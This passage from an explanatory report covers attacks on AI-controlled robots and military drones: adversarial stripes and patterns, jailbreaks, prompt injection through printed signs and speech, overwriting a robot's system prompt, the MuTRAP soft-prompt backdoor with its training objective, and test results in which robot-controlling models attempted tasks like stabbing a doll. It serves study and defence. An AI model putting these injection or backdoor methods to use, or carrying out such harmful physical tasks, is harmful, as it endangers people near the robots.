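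Stripes can also mislead a robot's sense of distance. A pair of cameras judges distance by how far an object shifts between the two views:

distance = (focal length × gap between cameras) ÷ shift

When two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 10 cm apart, a wall 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between their images. If stripes on the wall repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour and measure a shift of 5 or 15 pixels, which makes the wall appear 20 or 6.7 metres away. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes could make vehicles and robots misjudge distance in this way, and might lead to a sudden manoeuvre or a collision.

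### Decoys, nets and tyres

Armies already have cheaper ways to deceive an observer, so an adversarial pattern is useful only if it improves on them. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported, citing US and Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. Camouflage nets and smoke can hide a vehicle from both people and software, whatever model the software uses.

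Satellite photographs from 2023 showed car tyres spread over the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base, a tactic between camouflage and an adversarial pattern. Some missiles compare their camera image with a stored picture of the target, and the tyres change the aircraft's outline and texture. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

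No public test shows how many missiles the tyres have diverted. Ukraine's video of its June 2025 drone raid on Russian air bases shows drones hitting bombers that had tyres on them. Pilots steered those drones remotely, and a person can easily recognise a bomber under a few dozen tyres.

Wooden launchers drew ten missiles, and there is no public evidence that computed patterns have matched that result in the field. DARPA's *SABER* page describes adversarial attacks as "theoretical" and not yet practically demonstrated in operational settings.

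Patterns may have two advantages over nets. A painted vehicle can drive and fight, while one under a net has to stay still. And if thousands of drones run the same model, a pattern that fools it would fool all of them until their owner updated the software, which would be another common-mode failure. These advantages matter more as more drones choose their targets with nobody watching the video.

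### Errors that spare a target and errors that create one

Nearly all of the vehicle tests above measured hiding, in which the software misses a vehicle that is there. The attacker then wastes a drone or loses a chance to strike. A false target, in which the software labels a bus or a friendly truck as an enemy tank, is more dangerous because the weapon can then attack civilians or its own side.

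False targets are a problem even without an attacker, because civilian vehicles usually outnumber tanks. Suppose a drone searches an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. It recognises 9 of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks, so 10 of its 19 targets are civilian. If an attacker raises that 1% to 5%, 50 of its 59 targets are civilian.

Hiding tanks can also endanger civilians. If the enemy's patterns reduce the number of recognised tanks from 9 to 3, the drone still mistakes 10 civilian vehicles for tanks, so 10 of its 13 targets are now civilian. A drone that attacks the first vehicle it labels as a tank would then hit a civilian vehicle 77% of the time instead of 53%, even though nobody altered the civilian vehicles.

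If a weapon spares anything it recognises as an ambulance or a friendly vehicle, a pattern that prevents this recognition removes the protection. This can be as harmful as hiding a vehicle from the weapon.

Creating false targets is harder for an attacker than hiding its own equipment. An army can paint its own tanks, but to make the enemy's drones attack enemy trucks it has to get a pattern onto or close to those trucks. There is also little experimental evidence that such patterns work. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' variants, the share of background that the software mistook for vehicles rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, but this was a side effect, and the scattered pixels did not form the shape of a tank. A decoy is a simpler way to misdirect fire. For example, a dummy launcher placed among houses draws fire onto the houses.

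After a weapon strikes the wrong target, its owner may not know whether the software failed by itself or someone deceived it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on military AI could affect escalation and the ability to establish who was responsible. A government could mistake its own drone's error for an enemy attack and retaliate.

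### How much the defences help

The simplest defence is to clean up the image before it reaches the model. Wang and colleagues tried compressing and blurring the robot's camera images. The failure rate fell from 81% to 79% with compression and to 80% with blurring, so neither helped much.

Training on attacked images works better, but it makes the network less accurate on clean ones. In 2018 Madry and colleagues at MIT tested this on small colour photographs, allowing the attacker to change each pixel by about 3% of its range. An ordinary network classified 95% of clean images correctly but only about 4% of attacked ones. A network trained on attacked images classified 87% of clean images and 46% of attacked ones correctly. Like Chung and Zhang's voltage controller, a network trained this way is best protected against the kind of attack it trained on.

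Other software tries to find a patch and remove it from the image. Shrestha and colleagues tested no defences, but they suspect that their smooth, printable decals would be harder to find than the noisy patterns researchers usually use to test such software. Woo and Lee suggest checking whether a vehicle's score behaves oddly over successive video frames. This check should remove brief errors, but a printed pattern stays in view and can cause the same error in every frame.

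A drone can also carry several kinds of sensor, because a pattern computed for a colour camera may have no effect on a thermal one. The benefit depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each miss 20% of real targets and each mistake 5% of civilian vehicles for targets, and their errors are independent:

| Rule for attacking | Real targets missed | Civilian vehicles labelled as targets |
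|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 20% | 5% |
| Both sensors must agree | 36% | 0.25% |
| Either sensor is enough | 4% | 9.75% |

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false targets to a twentieth, but it makes hiding easier, since an enemy needs to fool only one of them. An army that cares most about civilians should accept that trade-off. However, the sensors' errors may not be independent, since a dummy tank with a heater inside can fool both. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, notes that attackers can also deceive lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

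Having a person check each target before the weapon fires mainly protects against false targets. Someone looking at the video will usually recognise a bus with a strange poster on its roof as a bus, although a good decoy can fool the person too. The check does not help with hidden targets, because the software never shows them to the person.

Human review also takes time, which armed forces want to save. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that at a US-led exercise in Morocco in 2026, a process that once might have taken two or three hours took three minutes with AI, and a person still approved the target. A US officer there said that systems able to fire without a person's approval already exist, but did not say whether anyone had used them in real operations. If a reviewer with enough time rejects 90% of false targets, the 50 false targets in the example above become 5. If haste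 reduces that rate to 50%, 25 remain. Both rates are assumptions, and the reporting on the exercise includes no measured rate.

### DARPA's tests on military robots

Most evidence about these attacks comes from laboratories where, as DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out, researchers control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA set up SABER, a 24-month programme, to find out what happens outside the laboratory. It is building a red team, an authorised group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. The programme covers software that recognises and classifies things, but not language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

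The plan has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle crossing difficult terrain. In the other, it tries to make a small drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The red team may combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. For example, it can jam the drone's link to remove the human pilot, then feed false input to the software that takes over. Bastian wrote that no earlier work had combined these methods.

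Bastian scores the red team with

R = 1 ÷ (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and the attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 km/h to 10, then P is also 0.5 and R is 2. The programme's main target is a 20% improvement by the third of four experiments, which in this example means an R of 2.4. To reach that without changing T or C, the red team would have to cut the vehicle's average speed to 5 km/h.

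The formula gives higher scores to attacks that are cheap and quick as well as damaging, which makes it a fairer guide to battlefield risk than success rate alone. But both exercises measure whether the robot fails at its task, and neither that nor an attack's speed would show how often the attack made a weapon choose the wrong target.

DARPA awarded SABER contracts in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February, and BidPulsar, which collects US government contract notices, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin the same month. On 4 May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No SABER results have been made public, and some may never be, because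 Bastian's plan classifies part of the work.

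## Turning a robot with words or hidden triggers

Robot makers are adding language models to their robots so that people can give orders in ordinary speech, but DARPA's SABER programme leaves these models out. An attacker can redirect such a robot with a spoken sentence, a printed sign or a word planted in its training data, and may not need a stolen key or a software flaw.

### From a request to a motor command

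Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to slice an apple. Recognition software lists the objects in the camera images. A language model uses the request and this list to write a task plan, a sequence of simple actions such as finding the apple, putting it on the board and picking up the knife. Other software can then check that the robot has a skill for each action and that the objects are there. A movement program turns each action into positions for the robot's joints, and a controller turns those into motor commands. Vision-language-action models do not write a plan that can be checked.

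The language model usually runs on a central server that many robots share (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, *MuTRAP*, 2025). The robot's software also sends the model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which describe its role, skills and rules.

The model receives its standing instructions, the owner's request and any words the camera or microphone picked up as one sequence of text and images, and it bases its reply on the whole sequence. Makers label the parts and train the model to give its standing instructions more weight, but this only makes it more likely to follow the right source. Unlike a signed MAVLink command, a sentence in the model's input carries no proof of who sent it, so a stranger's order can look as valid as the owner's.

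A model can write a refusal and a harmful plan in the same reply, and the robot's motors follow the plan. One defence that Al Nahian and colleagues discuss looks for mismatches between the refusal and the plan.

A model that refuses in a chat may also fail to recognise the same danger through a robot's camera. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always safe when they read a description of the situation. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.

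### Requests that a robot should refuse

A jailbreak is a request phrased to make a model break its rules. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built RoboPAIR, a program that searches for such requests automatically. Tarantola reports in *AI-controlled robots can be jailbroken, and the results could be disastrous* that it succeeded every time on three platforms: a Unitree Go2 robot dog, a wheeled research robot and a simulated self-driving car. The researchers could then make them do dangerous things, such as driving through road crossings without stopping.

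Two years later, attackers may not need a jailbreak. On 18 September 2026 Robocurve, a US company that tests robot safety, published RoboHarm, for which it gave three AI systems control of a pair of real robot arms. It asked every system to do five dangerous tasks 20 times each, including stabbing a baby doll and putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Downing (2026) noted in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* that the models tried these tasks without a jailbreak.

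OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of its 100 tasks and completed about six in ten. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 80 and completed 34, according to iFeng's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026). The third system, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct2, completed six. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* points out that MolmoAct2 cannot reply in words, so nobody could tell whether it had declined the other tasks or failed at them.

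Fable refused to stab the doll in all 20 attempts, but it refused none of the four tasks where the danger was less obvious. At the toaster, Fable completed only 6 of 20 attempts and Astra 7, mostly because the arms were clumsy. That protection will disappear as robots become more skilful.

Robocurve's follow-up in November, RoboSpoof, tested whether altering the camera images makes the models less likely to refuse harmful tasks. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google controlled two robot arms. According to ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026), the models attempted the harmful task in 81 of 300 trials with clear video, 263 with blurred video and 291 when the researchers had made the dangerous object look harmless, for example by making the doll look like an apple.

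The blur imitated a poor lens, so a dirty camera might weaken a robot's refusals without any attacker. The researchers gave the harmful orders themselves, so RoboHarm and RoboSpoof are evidence about a robot with a malicious user. An outsider would first have to get an instruction to the robot.

### Instructions in the robot's surroundings

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing another task. For a robot, this material can be a sign on a wall. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes CHAI, a method from a team that includes Alvaro Cárdenas, co-author of the 2008 papers on attacks against control systems. CHAI first searches for effective words in English, Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of English and Spanish, then adjusts the sign's colour, size and position.

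The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes a test in which a simulated drone had to make an emergency landing on either an empty roof or a crowded one. A sign on the crowded roof made it choose that roof 68.1% of the time, and 92% in a more complete flight simulation. Signs also misled a driving model 81.8% of the time. In one case the model detected pedestrians in the road and still chose to turn towards them.

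Large letters are affected less by distance and printing than the patterns in the vehicle tests, and CHAI needs no access to the target's software. But signs that simply stated an order, without the researchers' optimisation, often had no effect on the model.

Four researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design tested printed sheets on a real robot arm with a camera. They ran 5,670 trials with models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). The sheets ranged from ordinary signs to text that redefined the task, claimed to come from someone in authority or contradicted the owner's order. The attacks' success varied by model and was high for some sheets that claimed authority or directly contradicted the order.

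At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the group BT6 showed a similar attack on a Unitree Go2 that ran Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the attack reached the robot only through its camera and microphone, and that the group did not break into the controller, steal credentials or change the firmware. Speech near the robot could make it behave more aggressively, and a printed code with instructions to run at a person and jump also changed its behaviour noticeably. Antipov gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attack works.

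BT6 also described a failure in which the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later orders because of earlier input. An operator who notices the attack and tells the robot to stop may get no response. The emergency stop therefore needs a path to the motors that bypasses the language model.

Demonstrations can make spoken commands seem to do more than they did. At a security conference in Shanghai in late 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid struck a mannequin on the head after a single spoken command. The investment firm Activant Capital's report *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) explains that the team had already gained access to the robot's operating system and taken control of its motors. The attack then spread to other robots nearby. The spoken command triggered the attack, but the attack depended on software flaws of the kind researchers have found in several Unitree models.

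*Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at the hacker conference 39C3, described a prompt injection against the AI agent built into Unitree's robots that let the speakers run their own code with full control of the robot's computer. Prompt injection can therefore do more than make a robot move wrongly if the robot's agent can run programs.

### Rewriting the standing instructions

An attacker who can change the system prompt does not need prompt injection. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, tested this on the Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot from Pollen Robotics. They first tried eleven prompt injections of five kinds, including false claims to be the operator and attempts to bypass its safety rules, and all of them failed.

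The researchers then used the settings page of the robot's companion app, where an owner can edit the robot's personality. In the mode they tested, any device on the same network could open the page without logging in. Attacks from the robot's own computer and from another device on the network both worked. Each took less than two seconds, and the new instructions remained after a restart.

The demonstrated effects were harmless. The robot answered in French after one attack and in Spanish after the other. The researchers rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10 for severity. Their eleven handwritten attempts are too few to show that the model resists injection in general. But the comparison shows why training a model to refuse does not help here. The attacker had written the model's standing instructions, and the model followed them as its maker intended.

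This is the same missing login that INCIBE found on the Vision 60's administration page. Akingbola and colleagues looked for it in 59 public software projects and found it in 10 of the 11 genuine applications whose code they could check. These were developers' projects, so the count doesn't show how common the flaw is in robots on sale. The fix is also ordinary, and another service in the same Reachy app used it by accepting connections only from the robot's own computer.

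### A backdoor in a bought model

In the attacks described so far, the robot's model was intact when its maker released it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when a trigger is present. MuTRAP, which Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University in New York State presented at the robotics conference IROS 2026, plants one in a robot's task planner.

A general language model knows little about a particular robot's job, and retraining it is expensive. Owners can instead leave the central model unchanged and tune a soft prompt, a short block of numbers that the robot sends before every request to steer the model's answers. Al Nahian and colleagues put the backdoor in the soft prompt. Their attacker either tunes it for the robot's owner or supplies the training examples. Many robotics companies do not train their own models and might rely on a third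 party with the expertise or computing power, according to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*.

The tuning adjusts the soft prompt P to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over the training examples:

L(F(P, x), y) + L(F(P, x, t), y*)

F is the unchanged central model, x a request, y the proper plan for it, t the trigger word and y* the attacker's plan. L measures how far the model's plan is from the desired one. The first term keeps the robot useful, and the second trains it to produce the attacker's plan whenever the trigger appears.

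The researchers tested this with seven open models and two triggers each. With a trigger in the request, the planners scored between 97.3% and 100% for producing the harmful plan, which was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a person's hand. Without a trigger, they scored at least 99.4% for avoiding harmful steps. The first score gives one-third credit for each step, including finding the knife. Even if every step missing at the lowest score was the cut, about 92% of the plans still included it.

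The backdoored planners also did their normal work about as well as clean ones. Across six simulated household tasks, the average success rate for one model was 70.7% with the backdoor and 68.8% without it. Results for single tasks differed much more, in both directions, but an owner comparing averages would not notice the backdoor. Inspecting the language model would not reveal it either, because MuTRAP leaves that model clean. Some press accounts, including Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, wrongly place the backdoor there.

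An attacker might want many triggers, so that the others still work if the owner discovers one. When the researchers used ten triggers taken from earlier studies or picked at random, unrelated words set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time, which would soon expose it. They therefore had the training process choose the ten triggers. The weakest of these still scored 97.5%, and unrelated words set off the attack 2.5% of the time.

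That remaining 2.5% may let a careful buyer find the backdoor. If accidental activations were spread evenly over unrelated words, a tester who added one random word to each of 100 requests would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one harmful plan. Al Nahian and colleagues measured this rate on only one small, old model and did not test this defence.

They also ran the planner on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger, the robot put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and used it on the toy hand. This was a single demonstration without a success rate. The study covers only household tasks and no proprietary models. The attacker also still has to get the trigger word into a request after the robot is in use.

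### A second model as judge

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence the same group presented at IROS, uses a second language model to judge the plan before the robot carries it out. This is difficult because each step of a harmful plan may look harmless on its own. For example, a robot can put medicine in a box and, several chores later, throw the box away.

PROTEA first shortens the description of the room by removing objects that the plan does not use. It then goes through the plan one step at a time, keeps a record of how the room has changed and stops the robot if the judge finds a step malicious. The judge sees the actions and the state of the room but not the user's request, so a trigger word in the request cannot reach it.

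To test this, the researchers started from 750 harmless plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them, such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker. In the hardest cases, five or more harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simple check, in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full description of the room at once. For three of the six judge models, they published these results for both methods:

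| Judge model | Harmful plans caught, simple check | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were correct, simple check | Alarms that were correct, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these judges, the more elaborate method, PROTEA, caught no more harmful plans than the simple check and raised more false alarms. When the judges looked at one step at a time, they treated innocent actions, such as walking towards a bin, as suspicious. The other three models caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans with the simple check, and PROTEA increased that share substantially. An owner with a capable judge model is therefore usually better off with the simple check.

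False alarms matter more in use than in the test because real attacks are rare. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 plans a month, one of which is malicious, and the judge wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones. The judge would raise about 50 false alarms for one real attack, and the owner might start to ignore the alarms.

Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on their own set of plans, not on those that MuTRAP's backdoor produces. A plan to cut a hand should be easier to spot than one involving medicine hidden in a box, but nobody has measured this. The judge also depends on a correct description of the room. If an altered image causes a doll to be described as an apple, the judge will approve a plan to cut the apple.

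### Limits that do not depend on the model

A model refuses harmful requests only with some probability, and an attacker can often try again. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. A cap on speed or force in the motor controller does not weaken with repeated attempts, and it applies equally whether the command came from the owner, a sign or a backdoor.

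The energy in a collision grows with the square of the robot's speed. A 35 kg robot carries ½ × 35 × 2² = 70 joules at 2 m/s and about 4.4 joules at 0.5 m/s. A limit on where the robot may go can keep it away from people altogether. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) concluded from RoboHarm's 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials that refusal is a weak physical safety boundary.

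The model must not be able to change or disable the limits. BT6 reported a Go2 command that turns off obstacle avoidance, and an attacker could use it before doing anything else. Limits on speed and force also can't prevent harmful tasks that a robot can do slowly and gently. The simulated robot that brought a toddler a knife could have stayed within any sensible cap. Stopping that takes a refusal, a plan check or a rule that the robot may not handle knives.

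Some humanoids use a more flexible limit called a safety filter, a program between the robot's controller and its motors. The controller proposes a movement u₀, and the filter looks for the movement u that

minimises |u − u₀|², provided that the robot moves away fast enough from anything it is too close to

If nothing is too close, many filters let the proposed movement through unchanged. Their designers can prove that the robot stays safe as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

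*Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed how an ordinary user can exploit those assumptions. The right settings for a filter depend on the task and the surroundings, and there is no general method for finding them everywhere a robot might work. The filters in the study also account for only the current moment, so moving away from one obstacle can bring the robot closer to another, until no available movement avoids both.

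Their attacker asks the robot to do an extra task while it is busy with another, as a visitor might ask a hospital robot for a glass of water. Both tasks are harmless, and the robot can do either safely, but the extra task leaves it in a position from which the filter can no longer protect it during the original one. The researchers' search tool found such tasks for all seven types of filter they tested, in simulation and on a real Unitree G1, which collided with objects. The simulated tests used 35 situations that were already vulnerable, so they do not measure how common such situations are.

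A fixed cap on speed or force is harder to exploit in this way because it does not depend on finding a safe movement in time. It makes collisions less harmful but does not prevent them. Cutting the power works for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

### What this means for armed robots

The robots in these tests were research arms, a small social robot, robot dogs and humanoids. BT6 noted that police and armed forces already use or test machines like the Go2, and that these machines can carry extra equipment. Armed forces are therefore interested in the same hardware, but this is not evidence that a language model directs an armed robot.

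The tracking software in some attack drones does not interpret written orders, so it would not follow instructions on a sign. A commander might still use a language model earlier in the process, for example to turn a spoken order into routes for several vehicles. To manipulate that model, an attacker would have to get text into the orders or reports it reads.

An armed robot may also be harder to attack than the laboratory machines because it accepts only a short list of commands, carries no microphone, or keeps its model on a closed network. On a battlefield, however, the enemy controls part of the surroundings and can put up as many signs as it likes. The success rates above come from other machines and tasks, so they don't show whether these protections outweigh the enemy's advantage.

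MuTRAP's attack seems the most likely to carry over to military robots, because it depends much more on who trains the model than on the kind of robot. Armed forces buy software from contractors, who may use tuning data from someone else. An attacker would need access to the training and a way to deliver the trigger later. This is easier for someone inside the organisation who has planted a hidden loyalty in its AI.

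## Captured, stolen and misdirected military robots

Planting a hidden loyalty takes an insider and considerable skill, but most other ways of misusing a military robot take less. Soldiers pick up crashed drones, thieves can steal machines from storage, and a commander can give a robot a wrongful order.

### Drones that change sides

Capture is better documented than theft or misdirection. In May 2026 a Russian soldier told the state news agency TASS that his workshop in occupied Donetsk sorted through about 1,500 Ukrainian drones every two weeks and built 300 to 400 working ones from them. RBC-Ukraine's *Russians turn captured Ukrainian drones into 'Frankenstein' weapons and send them back* (2026) reports that Russian units bring the drones down with electronic warfare and send them to the workshop, where one team strips them for circuit boards, motors and frames. Another team rewrites the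 firmware so that the drones work on Russian frequencies, and the people who assemble them also train the pilots.

The soldier had reason to boast, but even his figure comes to only about 3,000 captured drones a month, while Ukraine's procurement agency delivered more than 86,000 fibre-optic drones a month in early 2026. No army publishes how many of its drones the enemy recovers, so outsiders can't tell how typical this workshop is. At this rate, captured small drones are mainly a source of spare parts.

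Heavy drones are worth more effort to repair. The Vampire is a Ukrainian six-rotor bomber that Russian troops call Baba Yaga, after the witch in Slavic folk tales. According to *Russians are repairing captured Ukrainian Vampire drones* (Levytska, 2026), Russian workshops have repaired Vampires since 2024, and Russian businesses offer dozens of 3D-printed parts for them. A Canadian analyst known as Roy attributes the repairs to Russia's failure to build its own heavy bomber drones. Russian soldiers say more than 20 captured Vampires fly on the Kherson front.

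Ukraine also reuses captured drones. In Espreso TV's *Boomerang effect*, a spokesman for a Ukrainian assault brigade said its soldiers had landed about 20 Russian FPV drones intact in one year and would reprogram them to fly back toward Russian forces.

Good cryptography does little to stop captors from reusing a robot. A captor who cannot forge the owner's commands can replace the control board, and the motors will work with the new one.

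There are no public capture figures for ground robots, but UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* shows how many opportunities for capture there are. If one mission in 200 ended with a robot stranded within the enemy's reach, Ukraine would lose 125 a month that way. A ground robot that loses its link usually stops where it is, so it may be in better condition than a crashed drone. It is also heavy, and anyone retrieving it has to work under enemy drones.

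Military robots can also be captured outside a war. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship picked up a US Navy underwater glider off the Philippines as an American crew was about to recover it. China returned it five days later.

### What the captor learns

Engineers can copy a captured drone even if it no longer flies, as Iran did with the RQ-170. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukrainian troops gave volunteers a captured Russian fibre-optic drone, and engineers at the Czech company SPARK used it as the basis for their own model for Ukraine, the Jan Žižka.

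Wreckage also provides evidence about the supply chain. Ukraine shot down a jet-powered Russian Geran-4 in mid-August 2026, and Ukrainian intelligence found American and European parts in it that had been made only months earlier, so Russia was still obtaining new Western components despite sanctions (Yurchenko, 2026, *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*).

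Owners have tried to make captured drones risky to reuse. In April 2025 Forbes reported that some Ukrainian drones carried malware that could damage a captured drone's USB port, block new firmware, or help Ukraine locate whoever flew it next. This should deter soldiers trying to reprogram a drone quickly more than workshops that strip drones for motors and frames. There is no public information on how many drones carry such software or how often it has worked.

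### The warning about a staged attack

If someone attacks with a captured drone, whoever finds the wreck may blame the country that built it. On 20 July 2026 Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that Russia had captured a large number of Ukrainian drones. He warned that Russia might use them against NATO countries or in a false-flag attack, which is staged to look like someone else's work (Defense News, *Russia may use captured Ukrainian drones against Poland and Baltics, Warsaw warns*, 2026).

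Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, gave a similar warning on 6 August. Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026) names Baltic infrastructure as the possible target. Kaunas said one aim would be to make NATO hesitate and reduce its support for Ukraine, but Calea Europeană's *Lituania avertizează că Rusia ar putea folosi drone ucrainene capturate* notes that he gave no time, place or specific target. The Kremlin had dismissed the earlier warnings as scare stories.

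Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, later said that his country had the same information as Poland, according to UNN's *Lithuania has intelligence about possible Russian hybrid attacks against Ukraine's allies*. This may not be independent confirmation, because some of the governments raising the alarm cited intelligence that the United States had shared with them. Defense News found in July that no Western government had published any primary intelligence, and the Lithuanian statements added none. However, Western governments also warned publicly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and they were right.

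The public evidence from the field is thin. NV's *Russia likely using captured Ukrainian drones for provocations* describes video from a Ukrainian interceptor that shows a drone with the wing and body shape of Ukraine's long-range FP-1 and FP-2. From this, the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi concluded on 1 August that Russia had probably begun flying captured ones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russia was repairing such drones for future provocations. However, a drone's shape does not show who launched it, and Ukraine benefits if people blame Russia for every stray drone.

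Militarnyi also pointed to a drone that exploded near the Moldovan village of Lopatna on 8 June, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. Moldova's foreign ministry said the drone was very probably of Ukrainian origin, but Ukraine's foreign minister said it was Russian. Both could be right if Ukraine built the drone and Russia launched it, but nobody has published evidence of that.

Estonia has been more reserved. Its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, told The Times that he saw no reason to speculate about scenarios like this one, according to Digi24. He wanted NATO to focus on quickly establishing who was responsible for an incident. Mārtiņš Vargulis, the former Latvian defence official, said this takes at least several days. If a diverted drone killed civilians, a government would face pressure to respond well before then.

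In November the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that Polish security services had disrupted a Russian plan to stage a deadly attack near the Kaliningrad border and blame Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *'The goal was to halt aid to Ukraine'* relays the account, which comes from unnamed officials. The account supports the suspected motive but does not describe the method or mention captured drones.

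At the start of December, anonymous pro-Russian accounts made the reverse accusation, claiming that Ukraine had brought 200 Russian drones to Kyiv to repair and fly against Europe. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation said that there was no evidence for this and that Moscow might be preparing an alibi, according to Факты ICTV's *ЦПД опроверг фейк о 200 российских дронах в Киеве* (2026).

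Investigators could test either story by examining a wreck. A serial number identifies the maker, and the owner's records may show when that drone went missing. Radar tracks or a navigation log could reveal the launch point, and rewritten firmware or a foreign radio would suggest that someone had rebuilt the drone. For this to work, Ukraine would have to share sensitive records of its own losses within days.

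### Criminals and terrorists

Criminals can obtain drones without capturing or stealing military ones. Europol, the EU's police agency, published *The Unmanned Future(s)* on 8 December 2025. According to Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, it calls 2022 the turning point when organised crime began using uncrewed systems in the air, on land and under water. The Irish Examiner's *'We must match drone and robot tech'* quotes Europol's finding that gangs can now build "professional and advanced drones in an artisanal way". Some pilots sell their services online, so people can order a crime without knowing how to fly a drone.

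Europol also wrote that advanced weapons have "spilled over into organised crime and terrorism" (quoted in Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*), but the evidence for stolen military drones is much weaker than that suggests. In one of Europol's scenarios for 2035, terrorists attack cities with swarms of drones, possibly scavenged from war zones. Martim Brandão, a robotics lecturer at King's College London, told Hart (2025), in *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035*, that he was not aware of evidence for this prediction.

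Reports of drones near airports need similar care. Euronews' fact-checkers found that drone disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025. But Europol warns that some sightings turn out to be ordinary aircraft, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*.

The well-documented attacks used commercial machines. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters around Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In August 2018, two commercial drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a speech in Caracas. The Mexican army counted 260 attacks by bomb-dropping drones between January and mid-August 2023, most of them by drug cartels. Smugglers have also turned to uncrewed boats, and in July 2025 Colombia's navy seized one with a Starlink antenna.

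There is often little reason to steal a military drone when a commercial one will do. A camera drone that can lift a grenade costs one or two thousand dollars, and anyone can buy it without attracting attention. A stolen military drone may need a matching ground station, cryptographic keys and a trained pilot, and its owner will look for it. Cheap military models are also built largely from commercial parts, so a thief gains little that a shop could not supply. The exception is the warhead, because explosives are hard to buy. This makes an armed drone from a front-line depot more attractive to thieves than an unarmed one.

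Incomplete records of weapons sent to Ukraine could hide some theft. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that more than $1 billion of sensitive US weapons sent there, a category that included attack drones, were missing from up-to-date inventories. The inspectors did not investigate whether anyone had diverted the weapons.

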